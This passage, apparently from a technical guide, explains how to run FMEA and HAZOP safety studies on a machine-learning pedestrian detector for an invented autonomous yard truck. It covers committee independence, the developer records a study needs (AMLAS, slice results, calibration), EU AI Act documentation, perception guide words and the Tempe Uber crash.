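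The hospital results suggest that extra people could form a second team. Two teams of seven together found about 83 failures, while each alone found 50. The study didn't include a single team of 14, so it doesn't show that two small teams are better than one large one, but people who haven't yet heard each other's ideas seem likely to produce more varied ones. Running two full studies would take much more staff time. The truck's committee could instead split in two for the flow from the filter to the brake controller, then combine the lists before discussing safeguards.

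Outside members can question assumptions that everyone in the company shares. In the hospital study, Shebl and colleagues sent the finished FMEAs to the 56 people who had not taken part. One consultant replied that the teams had missed important failures, such as not checking for allergies and not recording the patient's weight and age. That reply was useful, but only three of the 56 people responded, and one of them had no comments. Companies object that outsiders need time to learn the system and may see trade secrets. Outsiders can also be wrong about how a particular site works. Even if the company will not give an outsider a seat, it would be sensible to have one read the finished worksheet, and to arrange and pay for the reading in advance rather than hope for a reply.

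The committee also needs continuity, because members may leave before anyone carries out its recommendations. Shebl and colleagues point out this risk for FMEAs in the NHS, where doctors rotate between hospitals. Machine-learning studies face the same problem with annotators on short contracts and developers who move to the next project, so each action should belong to a post as well as a named person.

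### Independence from the developer

A developer of the model has to sit on the committee, because the other members would otherwise have to guess how the threshold was chosen or what changed in the last retraining. But developers also have reasons to play down the model's faults, since they may be defending months of work and a serious finding could delay the release. The organisers therefore need to decide which members should be independent of the project.

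In the NHS, a Clinical Safety Officer has much of the responsibility. The standard DCB0129 requires manufacturers of health IT systems to have one, and DCB0160 requires the same of organisations that use the systems. NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* says that the officer must be a senior clinician with current professional registration and training in clinical risk management. In the procedure that Tees, Esk and Wear Valleys NHS Foundation Trust wrote to comply with DCB0160, the officer oversees the risk assessment, contributes to the analysis, approves the documents and monitors incidents once the system is in use. The trust may not give the officer delivery objectives that conflict, or seem to conflict, with giving impartial advice on safety.

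That rule would work well for the yard truck too. A study leader could work for the truck company as long as her bonus and next promotion did not depend on the launch date. An outside consultant who hopes for the next contract from the same project manager also has a conflict of interest. Unlike a study leader, the NHS officer answers for the clinical conclusions as well as the process. This gives the officer authority, but it also means that they review an analysis they contributed to.

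People disagree about whether the job should require a clinician. The NHS AI and Digital Regulations Service's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971* contrasts the NHS rules with ISO 14971, the international standard for medical device risk management, which requires a suitable clinical professional on the risk team. A clinician can recognise harm that an engineer would overlook, but an experienced safety engineer may be better at finding its causes.

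NHS England is reconsidering the role of Clinical Safety Officer. The current versions of both standards date from 2018. According to NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards*, a public consultation on them ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026. NHS England asked whether to keep the requirement for an officer and whether experienced people without professional registration should be able to qualify. Its focus groups raised concerns that officers' skills and support vary between organisations, and all 11 groups held in 2025 identified gaps in the standards, including the governance of AI. The arrangement is therefore a useful model for independence, but the standards offer little help with what the officer should ask about a learned component.

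### When the supplier will not attend

The detector's supplier may refuse to send anyone to the yard operator's committee. It may worry about revealing how the model works or about liability for what its engineer says in a meeting. It may also have hundreds of customers and be unable to sit on a committee for each.

The NHS standards deal with this partly by dividing the work. The manufacturer carries out risk management under DCB0129 and, as the NHS AI and Digital Regulations Service explains, must inform the deploying organisation of any safety measures it is leaving to them. The organisation then assesses and implements those measures under DCB0160. For the truck, the detector's supplier might state in writing that the yard must keep the light above 20 lux, and the committee could act on that without the supplier attending.

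A written handover works less well for questions that arise during the discussion. The supplier's document may give the night miss rate but not how the annotators treated doubtful shapes. The committee can send written questions with a deadline and record any unanswered ones in the worksheet. Until an answer comes, it should assume the unfavourable one. For instance, it could assume that the detector misses people beside trailers at night and require a safeguard that doesn't depend on the detector, such as keeping the trucks out of those lanes while anyone is on foot there.

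Some safety managers would refuse to buy from a supplier who won't attend. This is easiest to enforce before the contract is signed, but a small yard may have no other supplier. A contract clause requiring the supplier to answer written questions and give notice of retraining is probably easier to get than attendance.

NHS England says that since 5 February 2026 English law has allowed information standards to require the health service's IT providers to comply with them. The existing versions of DCB0129 and DCB0160 carry only the older duty to "have regard to" them, but the stronger powers are likely to matter when NHS England revises them.

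### Who may accept the remaining risk

Letting the committee decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable would save time, but the main argument for it is that a committee that has spent weeks on a system understands the risks better than a director who reads the summary. However, the committee would be judging safeguards it had proposed, and it usually cannot pay for better ones or stop the project.

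At Tees, Esk and Wear Valleys NHS Foundation Trust, the Clinical Safety Officer recommends whether a system should go live, and top management is accountable for the risk. The trust accepts low and moderate remaining risks. It accepts a significant risk if there is evidence that staff have reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable, and a high or very high risk only in exceptional cases where the clinical benefits justify it.

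The trust only partly separates the people who assess risk from those who accept it. Its core risk-management team consists of the Clinical Safety Officers and the Chief Clinical Information Officer, who is also one of the two people representing top management. The Chief Clinical Information Officer therefore helps to run the assessment and is accountable for accepting the result. That person will understand what they are signing, but may find it hard to reject work they took part in. Where a high risk remains after safeguards, a separate governance group approves or rejects the safety case, which provides some protection against this reluctance.

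For the yard truck, the site manager is a natural choice to accept smaller risks, since she can lower the speed limit or pay for better lighting. Risks that could kill someone should go to a director who doesn't depend on the yard's delivery figures. Because neither of them walks between the trailers at night, the committee member who represents people in the yard should be able to record a disagreement in the hazard log, the lasting record of hazards and actions. The director should then have to answer it in writing before the trucks start work.

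### Language models as assistants

In *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering*, Younus, Kabir and colleagues (2025) review proposals for using AI to find failures that committees miss. They describe traditional FMEA as labour-intensive and prone to the analysts' biases, and note that it often overlooks failures where one specialist's part meets another's. They argue that AI, including language models, could automate some of the work of identifying, classifying and ranking failures, but warn that these tools often lack transparency and are hard to interpret in the terms of a particular field. They suggest combining the tools with an ontology, a formal description of a system's parts, functions and failures that both people and programs can check.

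An ontology could help a language model track what each part sends to the others, but it contains only the failures and relations that people have entered. Younus and colleagues note that FMEA becomes speculative for new technology with no history of failures. A language model trained on existing documents is likely to have the same difficulty. Those documents are also unlikely to record that this yard's supervisor has got used to pressing "resume".

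A language model could be more useful for catching well-known failures that nobody mentioned. Omitted doses are a familiar kind of medication error, and a model asked how antibiotic treatment goes wrong in hospitals would very probably have listed them. Sorting good suggestions from bad takes time, though. Most of the scenarios that the older HAZID program proposed for chemical plants were wrong or not useful. Language models may do better, but a wrong suggestion in fluent prose can take longer to reject. If a model proposed 100 rows and each took three minutes to judge, a committee of seven would spend 35 person-hours on them, so one or two members should sift the list beforehand.

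Members should write their own rows before they see the model's list. If they see the list first, they may spend the session correcting it and miss ideas they would have had on their own. The recorder should mark which rows came from the model. A row should enter the worksheet only when a named member can explain how the failure would happen in this system. The model should not score the failures or count as one of the committee's independent teams, and running it twice does not provide the second opinion that a second group of people would.

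A committee can test an AI assistant by giving it the documents the committee used for a finished node, but not the worksheet. Suppose the committee recorded 30 valid failures and the assistant lists 40, of which 18 match the committee's, 6 are new and valid, and 16 are wrong or trivial. The 6 new failures would add a fifth to the committee's list, so the assistant would be worth using as a second reader. But it would have missed 12 failures the committee found, so the company could not safely replace any member with it.

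## What developers must record before the first session

The model developer and the data lead can answer some of the committee's questions from memory, but few people remember how many blurred night images a colleague deleted last winter. The committee needs such details in writing, early enough for every member to read them before the first session. Each record supports particular columns of the worksheet:

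| Record | Worksheet column | What the committee cannot decide without it |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements and operating domain | Deviation; failure mode | Whether an output is a failure at all |
| Origin, dates and selection of data | Cause | Whether the model has learned from conditions like the yard's |
| Labelling instructions and agreement between labellers | Cause | Whether the model or the label is wrong |
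| Exclusions and transformations | Cause | Which conditions nobody tested |
| How developers split the data | Occurrence | Whether to believe the test score |
| Training settings, code and model versions | Cause; action | Which model a row describes |
| Discarded runs | Occurrence | How much of the test score is luck |
| Results by slice, with sample sizes | Failure mode; occurrence | Whether a group of people needs its own row |
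| Calibration of confidence scores | Safeguards; detection | Whether a low score can serve as a warning |
| Known failures | Failure mode; safeguards | Whether the rest of the system can tolerate them |
| Changes since the last study | Action | Which old rows still hold |

The consequences column is missing because the harm to a person the model fails to detect depends more on the truck's speed and brakes than on anything the model's developers know.

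If the committee holds its HAZOP before the main image collection, as seems best for the yard truck, some of these records will only be plans. Members can still examine the draft labelling rules, and the recorder can leave the occurrence scores blank until there are test results.

### The AMLAS logs

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a University of York method for deciding what to record. It divides the work into six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. At each stage, developers produce documents, called artefacts, as evidence for a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

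Four of the artefacts are logs. In the data generation log, developers explain how they collected, processed and added to the data, and why the result meets the data requirements. The model development log covers the choice of model, its settings and the trade-offs behind them. The verification log lists the tests, the reason for each, and the steps taken to keep the test data from the developers. In the erroneous behaviour log, the team describes the wrong outputs it expects from the model and the wrong inputs the model may receive, so that engineers can design the rest of the system to cope with them.

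AMLAS also adds a verification set to the usual training, validation and internal test sets. It groups the training and validation data together as development data. People other than the developers hold the verification set and fill it with realistic cases chosen to break the model. The developers never see this set, which protects the final score even if they have used their own test set too often.

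Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, worked through the whole method for SMIRK, an emergency braking system for pedestrians that runs only in a simulator. SMIRK is a useful model for the yard truck because it has a camera, a learned pedestrian detector and brakes. They kept the operating domain very small: a rural road in clear daylight, with no other traffic, at most one pedestrian and no dirt on the sensors. The safety case was still large, with 34 artefacts. They found that they could apply AMLAS after some initial prototyping and still use what they had learned from it, so a company that has already built a prototype can still use the method.

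The method in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) is mainly intended for traditional components such as image classifiers, not generative models.

### Requirements and operating domain

The file should begin with the design intent, the operating domain and the data requirements that follow from them. Hawkins and colleagues sort data requirements into relevance (the data match the place of use), completeness (they cover the range of conditions there), accuracy (the labels and measurements are right) and balance (no important group is too rare).

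Covering every combination of conditions quickly comes to require a lot of data. Hawkins and colleagues describe a system that recognises 43 kinds of road sign at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and at eight levels of obstruction, which makes 16,856 combinations. The truck's developers might choose three light levels, four kinds of weather, four postures and three distances, or 144 combinations. Their 2,000 test pedestrians would average about 14 per combination, but many combinations would probably have none. The developers should list the empty combinations so that the committee can ask which of them occur in the yard.

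Committee members should also compare each requirement with the test meant to check it. Under SMIRK's requirements, the detector may miss a pedestrian within 80 m in two or more frames in at most 1 per cent of five-frame sequences, but the limit in the table of results is 3 per cent. The complete component scored 2.3 per cent on the verification data, so it passes the test but fails the requirement as written. One of the limits is probably a mistake, but a committee would need to know which before it could call the behaviour acceptable.

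### Where the data came from and who labelled it

For each batch of data, developers should record who collected it, where, when and with what equipment, and how they chose what to keep. Dates matter because, as Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues warn in *Introducing The ML FMEA*, slow data collection can leave a model trained on the wrong season, and firmware updates can change a sensor's data during development. If all the truck's images date from June to August, the committee has good reason to add low winter sun and wet ground to the causes column.

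The choice of people in the training data matters as much. Hawkins and colleagues cite an analysis of a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure, in which 93.6 per cent of the training patients were male. The model's reported accuracy was high, but that alone gave a hospital little reason to trust it for women.

Developers should include the full labelling instructions, with every revision, and a measure of how often labellers agree. Agreement across all images can be misleading when most of them show nobody. Suppose two people independently label 1,000 night images from the yard. Both find nobody in 900, both mark a person in 70, and only one marks a person in the other 30. They agree on 97 per cent of all the images, but on only 70 of the 100 where at least one of them marked a person. The committee needs the second figure because a missing label hides the model's failure to detect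 a person and can cause a correct detection to be counted as a false positive.

The way labellers settle disagreements can matter too. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study by Krause and others in which the same model for assessing images of the retina had 30 per cent fewer errors, in relative terms, when the researchers replaced a majority vote of three specialists with labels that the three had settled by adjudication. A committee that didn't know the labels had changed could easily attribute such an improvement to a better model.

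The file also needs the rule for matching the detector's output to the labels. Borg and colleagues accept a detection as correct if the predicted and labelled boxes share at least half of the total area they cover. If the overlap is smaller, they count a false positive, even when the predicted box contains most of a real pedestrian and braking would be right. In one example, a single stray pixel had probably made the labelled box much too large. They had to train their own team to understand that a false positive can involve a real pedestrian, and they use a separate term, "ghost braking", for braking when nobody is there. Without the matching rule, the truck's committee might copy the test's false-positive rate into the row for unnecessary stops, although that rate can include cases where braking would be right.

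### Exclusions, transformations and simulated data

The finished data set does not show which images were deleted. Suppose the truck's developers removed 1,200 blurred images, 900 of them from rainy nights, because labellers could not draw reliable boxes. The decision may have been reasonable, but it removed images of the conditions in which the detector is most likely to fail. The committee needs the number of deleted images, the reason for deleting them, a breakdown by condition and, ideally, a few of the images.

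Developers may also fill in or alter data. In an invented example from Hawkins and colleagues, many patients' records lack a blood pressure, so the developers estimate it from age. Anyone studying that model should know that some of the blood pressures are estimates, because these are likely to be least accurate for patients whose blood pressure is unusual for their age.

Simulated images need their own entry, including the simulator's settings. A simulator gives developers perfect labels and lets them stage scenes that would be dangerous in a real yard, but the scenes contain only what developers put in them. Borg and colleagues found little variation in their scenes apart from moving clouds, and say that this particularly limits the value of images without pedestrians. The truck's detector has to ignore tarpaulins, cones and coats hanging on a fence, so the committee could learn little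 about unnecessary stops in the yard from a low false-positive rate in such a simulator.

### Splits, versions and discarded runs

Developers should record the unit they used to split the data. Borg and colleagues kept all frames from one video sequence together when they separated training from validation data. They also used different simulated people in each of the three main sets. Their development data contained a casually dressed man, a woman in business-casual clothes and a man in business dress, while a child and a construction worker appeared only in the verification data. For the yard truck, the equivalent would be to split by person and by night. If the developers split the data by frame, the committee should treat the test score as an optimistic estimate.

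The file should identify the training code, data and settings precisely enough for another engineer to repeat the run. Borg and colleagues record that they used a standard detector with about 7.5 million trainable parameters and trained it from scratch for ten passes through the data. Each trained version should have a unique identifier that also appears on the truck, so that the committee can check that it is studying the version the yard runs.

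They also explain that they set their threshold at 0.448 because that kept false positives on the validation data to 0.1 per 100 images. On the internal test data within 80 m, the same threshold gave 0.42 per 100, about four times the limit. A committee given only the number 0.448 would not know that the developers chose it to limit false alarms rather than misses, or that the limit did not hold on new data.

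Developers rarely volunteer their discarded runs, since most are dead ends, but the committee needs the number of runs and their scores to judge how much chance may have improved the reported result. Suppose developers trained 20 versions of the truck's detector, and each truly misses 15 per cent of people at night. On a test with 200 night pedestrians, their scores would differ slightly by chance. If those differences were independent, the best of the 20 would on average miss only about 10 per cent, and the developers might report that figure in good faith. The effect would be smaller in practice because real versions tend to miss many of the same people. Testing the chosen version again on new data removes the problem.

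The list should also give the measure developers used to choose between versions. Borg and colleagues used detector software whose default measure gives 90 per cent of the weight to an average over ten overlap thresholds, most of them stricter than one half. They replaced it with a simpler measure that uses only the one-half threshold. For braking, finding the person matters more than drawing a precise box around them, so the version that scores best on the default measure might not be the safest.

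### Results by slice

Suppose a supplier offers the yard another detector and reports that it found 99 per cent of 10,000 test pedestrians, which means it missed 100. The supplier's slice record shows that 200 of the 10,000 were crouching workers. The detector found 160 of them, or 80 per cent, and missed 40. The other 60 misses were among the remaining 9,800 people, of whom it found 99.4 per cent.

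With only the overall figure, the committee would probably write one row with a miss rate of 1 per cent. With the slice record, it writes two:

| Failure mode | Test evidence | Existing safeguard | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not report a standing or walking person | 60 of 9,800 missed (0.6%) | Person may see the truck and step aside | Supplier to explain the 60 misses |
| Does not report a crouching worker | 40 of 200 missed (20%) | None; worker may be facing a wheel | Yard manager to keep trucks out of a lane while anyone works on a trailer |

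The overall miss rate also depends on the mix of people in the test. Crouching workers made up 2 per cent of the pedestrians in the supplier's test, but they might make up 10 per cent of the people beside the yard's trailers. The same detector would then miss about 2.6 per cent of people there.

Sample sizes show how far to trust the miss rate for each slice. With 40 misses among 200 people, the true miss rate is probably between 15 and 26 per cent. With 4 misses among 20, which is also 20 per cent, it could be from about 8 to 42 per cent. Both ranges assume the misses are independent.

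SMIRK's results are just as uneven. On the internal test data, the detector found 99.86 per cent of pedestrians overall, but only 78 per cent of those in a slice called "occluded". That slice had 778 of the 139,526 images and accounted for 169 of the 191 misses. Borg and colleagues counted pedestrians as occluded when their bounding box touched the edge of the image, so these people were entering or leaving the camera's view. A committee that read "occluded" in its usual sense might apply the 78 per cent to a mechanic half hidden by a trailer, which this test did not measure.

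A poorly named slice can also conceal a hazard. SMIRK has a second learned component that rejects detections unlike the training data, to prevent ghost braking. On the verification data within 80 m, it cut false positives from 330 to 23 but raised misses from 210 to 2,972. Over 90% of the extra misses were in the slice for males, where misses rose from 54 to 2,600, compared with 74 to 87 for females. The only adult male in the verification data was the construction worker, and the development data contained no construction workers, so his clothes are a more likely explanation than his sex.

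The detector still stayed within its limit on misses, and the simulated car braked for the construction worker in all four listed test drives that included him. But many people in a freight yard dress like construction workers, so the truck's committee would want a separate row for this case. The committee would also want to know that once SMIRK rejects an object, it keeps rejecting it regardless of what later frames show.

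### Calibration, known failures and changes

Developers check calibration by grouping reports with similar scores and counting how many in each group are correct. If the scores are well calibrated, about nine in ten reports that score 0.9 are correct. Developers should do this check separately for each important slice. Suppose the truck's detector gives 1,000 reports a score of about 0.9, and 900 of them are correct. Of the 800 reports made by day, 744 are correct (93 per cent), but of the 200 made at night, only 156 are (78 per cent). The overall check looks perfect even though the scores at night are much too high.

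Molloy and McDermid warn that the confidence measures of learned models are often not statistically robust, and that the models are often over-confident on inputs that were rare in training. If somebody proposes a safeguard based on the detector's confidence score, such as slowing the truck whenever the score is low, the committee should not credit it at night unless the developers have shown that the score falls when the detector is likely to be wrong.

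Developers should record known failures in the erroneous behaviour log. Borg and colleagues list poor results at the edge of the image and for distant children. They also report switching off the second component for anything closer than 10 m because it could not reliably tell objects from people at close range. This entry is useful because it gives a condition, an explanation and a response. Their log omits the construction worker, so a committee should also read the slice results. Developers should also record how long failures last. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that a system can ignore brief gaps in the detection of a person it has already seen, or go by the majority of several frames, but neither remedy helps if the detector misses the same person in every frame.

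When a committee meets again, it needs a list of what has changed in the model, the data, the camera and the yard. For a retrained model, the developers should run the old and new versions on the same test set and compare the results person by person. Suppose the truck's old detector missed 40 people and the new one misses 32. The new version may have found 22 of those 40 but missed 14 people whom the old version detected. The committee should start with those 14, because they may reveal a failure mode that isn't in the old worksheet.

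### Datasheets, model cards and Annex IV

Many developers already write datasheets and model cards, two formats that researchers proposed in the late 2010s. A datasheet describes what a data set contains, why its creators made it, how they collected, cleaned and labelled the data, and what it is suitable for. A model card describes a trained model's intended use, its test results for different groups or conditions, and its limitations. Both are good starting points that a committee can read in an hour. But developers usually write them for a wide range of possible users, without knowing about this yard or this truck. Unlike the AMLAS artefacts, these documents do not trace a hazard through a requirement to a particular test.

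The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires from providers of high-risk systems. Providers must describe where the data came from, how they selected, labelled and cleaned it, and the main characteristics of the validation and test data. They must report the system's accuracy for the specific groups of people on whom it is meant to be used, and any foreseeable unintended outcomes. The people responsible must date and sign the test reports. Providers must also describe relevant changes over the system's life and any pre-trained systems they used.

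That covers much of the committee's file, and the signatures are a useful addition. But the annex does not mention agreement between labellers, discarded runs or calibration, and a provider could arguably comply without giving the number of people in each slice. It also allows a general description of the training data, which may be too vague for the committee to fill in a cause. The committee should therefore ask for the underlying test results as well as the documentation prepared for regulators.

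These duties apply later than the EU originally planned. The National Law Review reports that an amendment, the AI Omnibus (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744), entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duties now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment and education, from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For high-risk systems built into products under the product safety laws listed in section A of the Act's Annex I, the date is 2 August 2028. That date may not apply to the truck's manufacturer, because SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* treats machinery as a special case. Whatever the legal deadline, the committee needs its records before the first session. Logs kept under the Act's separate duties for systems in operation do not replace these records.

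### Missing records and bought-in models

When a record is missing, the committee should first ask the supplier for it, starting with the records nobody else can reconstruct. A yard operator can measure a bought-in detector's miss rate itself, but only the supplier can say where the training images came from or what the labellers were told. The committee should ask early, because records disappear when projects end. None of Borg and colleagues' partners volunteered to store SMIRK's 185 GB of data long term, though the national organisation AI Sweden eventually agreed to. The industrial partners were also so wary of liability that the project removed most of the information about who had contributed what. A supplier of a commercial detector is likely to be at least as cautious.

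The supplier may itself have started from another company's model. If that is a general-purpose model, Annex XII of the AI Act, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the model's provider to tell companies that build on the model about the type and origin of its data and how the provider curated them, where applicable. This may still not reveal whether the original training data included the supplier's test images. Test images taken after training finished avoid this problem, because the model cannot have learned from them.

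An independent test needs only the detector's output and some scenes from the yard. Suppose the operator stages 300 encounters with crouching figures, using dummies where a person would be in danger. If the detector misses none of them, the operator can be 95 per cent confident that the true miss rate is below 1 per cent, provided the encounters are independent. The operator therefore needs to vary the figure, clothes, place and lighting, because 300 frames of one dummy amount to little more than one encounter. At 20 encounters a night, the test would take 15 nights. The operator should withhold the images from the supplier, who may otherwise train the next version on them, allowing it to pass without being any better in the yard.

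A test of this kind provides an entry for the occurrence column but often none for the cause column. If the detector misses crouching people, the operator still won't know whether the labellers skipped them or the training data contained too few. The cause matters because labellers who skipped crouching people may also have skipped people sitting or lying down.

Until it has evidence about a group, the committee should assume the worst result that the known figures allow. If a supplier reports only "99 per cent of 10,000", the detector missed 100. If the test included 100 crouching workers or fewer, it could have missed every one of them, so the row should say that the detector does not report crouching workers. Applying this standard to every imaginable group would make any bought-in model look useless, so it is more reasonable to apply it where a failure could kill somebody and members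 can explain how it might happen.

The remaining option is to use the trucks only in conditions for which there is evidence. The yard could run them only by day, or only in lanes closed to people on foot. Hawkins and colleagues recommend monitoring during operation whether such assumptions still hold, and give the example of a car that returns control to its driver when the light falls below a set level. The truck has no driver, so it would have to stop. Restrictions are expensive, and a manager who is losing the night shift will soon ask to lift them, so the hazard log should state in advance what evidence would be enough to do so. For night work under the truck's design intent, that would be about 3,000 independent night encounters without a failure, using the version of the model that the trucks will run.

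## Running a HAZOP on a perception model

The committee studying the yard truck's detector starts with a node list, a design intent and the developers' records. It still needs guide words that make sense for software that reports what is in a scene. For example, "reverse" can describe flow in a pipe, but its meaning for a list of pedestrians is not obvious.

### Guide words for what the detector reports

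Molloy and McDermid considered what each standard guide word could mean for the output of a perception system. They dropped "before" and "after", because they care about what the system reports and not the order in which it recognised things, and they added "intermittent". The table lists the meanings they gave the guide words, with examples from the invented truck.

| Guide word | Meaning for a perception system | Example from the truck |
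|---|---|---|
| No | Misses something relevant | Does not report a mechanic in the lane |
| More | Reports several things too many | Reports three people where there is one |
| Less | Misses several things | Reports one person in a group of three |
| As well as | Reports something that is not there | Reports a coat on a fence as a person |
| Part of | Misses an element of the scene | Draws its box around a mechanic's upper body only |
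| Other than | Gives the wrong class | Same as "no", because this detector reports only people |
| Reverse | Gets a sign wrong, such as towards and away | Does not apply, because this detector reports no direction |
| Early | Reports something sooner than safety requires | Reports somebody who will be gone before the truck arrives |
| Late | Reports something too late for safe behaviour | First reports a person at 6 m |
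| Intermittent | Reports something in some images but not others, or keeps changing its class | Loses a person for a second, then reports them again |

Molloy and McDermid illustrate several of these guide words with real failures. Software that looks for painted lines on airport taxiways also picked up the joins in the concrete ("more"). One Tesla displayed a cloud as a crossing truck ("as well as"), and another took the moon for an amber traffic light ("other than"). They concede that "intermittent" could count as a special case of "no", but think a committee is more likely to consider it if it has its own word. That seems right, because someone who is asked whether the detector misses people will probably picture a person it never detects.

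Their worksheet has nine columns: function, parameter, guide word, deviation, hazard, situation, consequences, causes and derived safety requirements. They record the situation because the same deviation can have different results in different places. In their study of a lane-keeping system, they consider each deviation on a motorway, on a smaller main road and in a town. A car that drifts out of its lane may end up on the hard shoulder of a motorway, but in oncoming traffic on a smaller main road. They also suggest a column for operating mode, because an error that is harmless at a steady speed may matter when the car pulls away from standstill.

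The committee works through the scenarios one at a time, each written as a use case. An earlier analysis of the whole vehicle should already have identified the hazards, so the perception HAZOP mainly looks for their causes. Molloy and McDermid treat sensing and interpretation together and examine what the system passes to the part that makes decisions. For the truck, this means comparing the filter's output with who is really in the lane.

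### "Late" and "intermittent" in the Tempe crash

Molloy and McDermid illustrate both words with the Uber crash that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe on the evening of 18 March 2018. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. The car approached at 45 mph as Herzberg pushed a bicycle across the road. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her first as a vehicle, and later also as an unknown object and a bicyclist. It tracked her until the crash but did not predict her path correctly.

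The system determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact. By then, the braking it was allowed to use could not prevent the crash, and Uber had designed it not to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. The system relied on the operator to take over, but she had been looking down while her phone streamed a television show. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, having slowed slightly only because it was preparing for a planned turn.

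A committee that applied "late" to the first detection alone would have found little wrong, because the car was still more than 100 m away at that point. The failures appear when it applies guide words to the other things the system had to work out:

| Parameter | Guide word | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of an object | None fits | Detected 5.6 s before impact and tracked until the crash |
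| Class | Intermittent; other than | Vehicle, unknown object, bicyclist |
| Predicted path | Other than | System did not predict that she would cross in front of the car |
| Recognition of a coming collision | Late | 1.2 s before impact |
| Emergency braking | No | Design ruled it out where it could only reduce the severity |

Molloy and McDermid say the software identified Herzberg as a pedestrian at 1.2 seconds. The NTSB's account doesn't support this, and Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle* quotes the investigators as finding that the system "never accurately classified her as a pedestrian". A committee relying on Molloy and McDermid's version might ask for faster classification of pedestrians, but the car needed to brake for anything about to enter its path, whatever its class.

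The system also responded later because it lost the record of her movement each time it reclassified her. According to *Blind Spot*, a secondary account of the crash, 1.5 seconds before impact the system planned to swerve around what it treated as a stationary obstacle. It abandoned the plan almost immediately, when the lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, indicated a moving bicycle on a collision course.

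Fortune (2019) reports that Uber told the NTSB its revised software would have identified Herzberg and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This is Uber's own estimate for a scene its engineers already knew, but it suggests that the sensors had delivered enough information in time and that much of the fault lay in how the software used it.

### A session on the yard truck

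Suppose the committee studies an invented scenario in which a truck drives along a marked lane at 5 m/s on a dry night. A mechanic stands in the lane with his back to the truck. The truck succeeds if it stops before reaching him. The brake controller starts to brake when the filter's output places a person in the lane within 12 m of the truck.

The study leader picks the parameter "time of first report" and the guide word "late". The test engineer says that at night, the score for people in dark clothes sometimes stays below 0.5 until the truck is quite close, and the members agree on 6 m as a realistic case. The truck needs 7.5 m to stop. It covers 2.5 m of the 6 m before the brakes engage, which leaves 3.5 m for braking. At 2.5 m/s², its speed on reaching the mechanic is:

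v² = 5² − (2 × 2.5 × 3.5) = 7.5, so v ≈ 2.7 m/s

The truck has four-fifths of the distance it needs to stop, but it still hits him at more than half its original speed because a braking vehicle loses most of its speed near the end, here in the last two metres. One remedy is a lower speed limit at night. At 4.3 m/s, the truck would stop in just under 6 m.

For "intermittent", the brake engineer explains that the controller currently releases the brakes as soon as the person disappears from the filter's output. The half-second delay then starts again when the person reappears. The recorder works through a case in which the detector reports the mechanic at 12 m, well in time, but loses him for one second:

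| Stage | Time | Distance covered | Distance left | Speed at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector reports him; brakes not yet on | 0.5 s | 2.5 m | 9.5 m | 5 m/s |
| Truck brakes | 0.5 s | 2.2 m | 7.3 m | 3.75 m/s |
| Detector loses him; brakes off | 1 s | 3.75 m | 3.6 m | 3.75 m/s |
| Detector reports him again; brakes not yet on | 0.5 s | 1.9 m | 1.7 m | 3.75 m/s |
| Truck brakes until impact | 0.6 s | 1.7 m | 0 m | 2.4 m/s |

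If the controller had kept braking after the first report, the truck would have stopped with 4.5 m to spare. The derived safety requirement therefore applies to the brake controller, and the developers can meet it without retraining anything. However, a false positive lasting a fraction of a second would then bring the truck to a complete stop.

The committee spends longer on "part of". The camera is 2 m above the ground, and the software estimates a person's distance by assuming that the bottom edge of the box marks their feet. The maintainer points out that mechanics often push tool carts that hide their legs, so the box ends at the waist, about 1 m up. A line from the camera to the man's waist drops 1 m and must drop another metre to reach the ground, which it does at twice his distance. When he is 6 m away, the software therefore reports 12 m. The controller brakes only when the reported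 distance reaches 12 m, so it starts braking when he is actually 6 m away, and the truck again hits him at 2.7 m/s.

Part of the worksheet could then look like this. The function and situation are the same throughout, so those columns are left out here.

| Parameter | Guide word and deviation | Consequence | Possible causes | Derived safety requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | No: mechanic never reported | Impact at 5 m/s | Dark overalls; few such images in training | Trucks stay out of a lane at night while anyone is on foot there |
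| Time of first report | Late: reported at 6 m | Impact at 2.7 m/s | Score below 0.5 until he is close | Speed limit of 4.3 m/s at night |
| Continuity | Intermittent: lost for one second | Impact at 2.4 m/s | Glare from a lamp | Controller brakes until the truck has stopped |
| Distance | More: placed at 12 m when he is at 6 m | Impact at 2.7 m/s | Cart hides his legs | Second sensor measures distance |
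| Presence | As well as: coat on a fence reported | Unnecessary stop; supervisor may get used to pressing "resume" | Few coats in training images | Supervisor checks the whole lane before pressing "resume" |
| Number | More: two people reported | None, because the truck brakes for one as for two | Reflection in a window | None |

The 4.3 m/s limit covers the case the committee chose, in which a man stands still and the detector reports him at 6 m. The limit would need to be lower for anyone walking towards the truck. Causes such as "few such images in training" also need to be followed up in the separate study of how the developers build the model.

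Working through the numbers catches mistakes in reasoning. Molloy and McDermid's worksheet for an emergency braking system reverses the effects of two errors. It lists braking too early as the result of overestimating the distance, and braking too late as the result of underestimating it. Their worksheet for cruise control implies the correct effects. In a real study, someone could easily have used the wrong row to decide which error the system could tolerate.

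A deviation that seems meaningless can also be useful. For a forward-facing radar, applying "reverse" to distance would mean that the detected vehicle is behind or inside the car carrying the radar. Molloy and McDermid keep the row because it leads to a requirement that the system reject impossible values. They cite a medical device that caused two deaths at least partly because it did not respond to such values.

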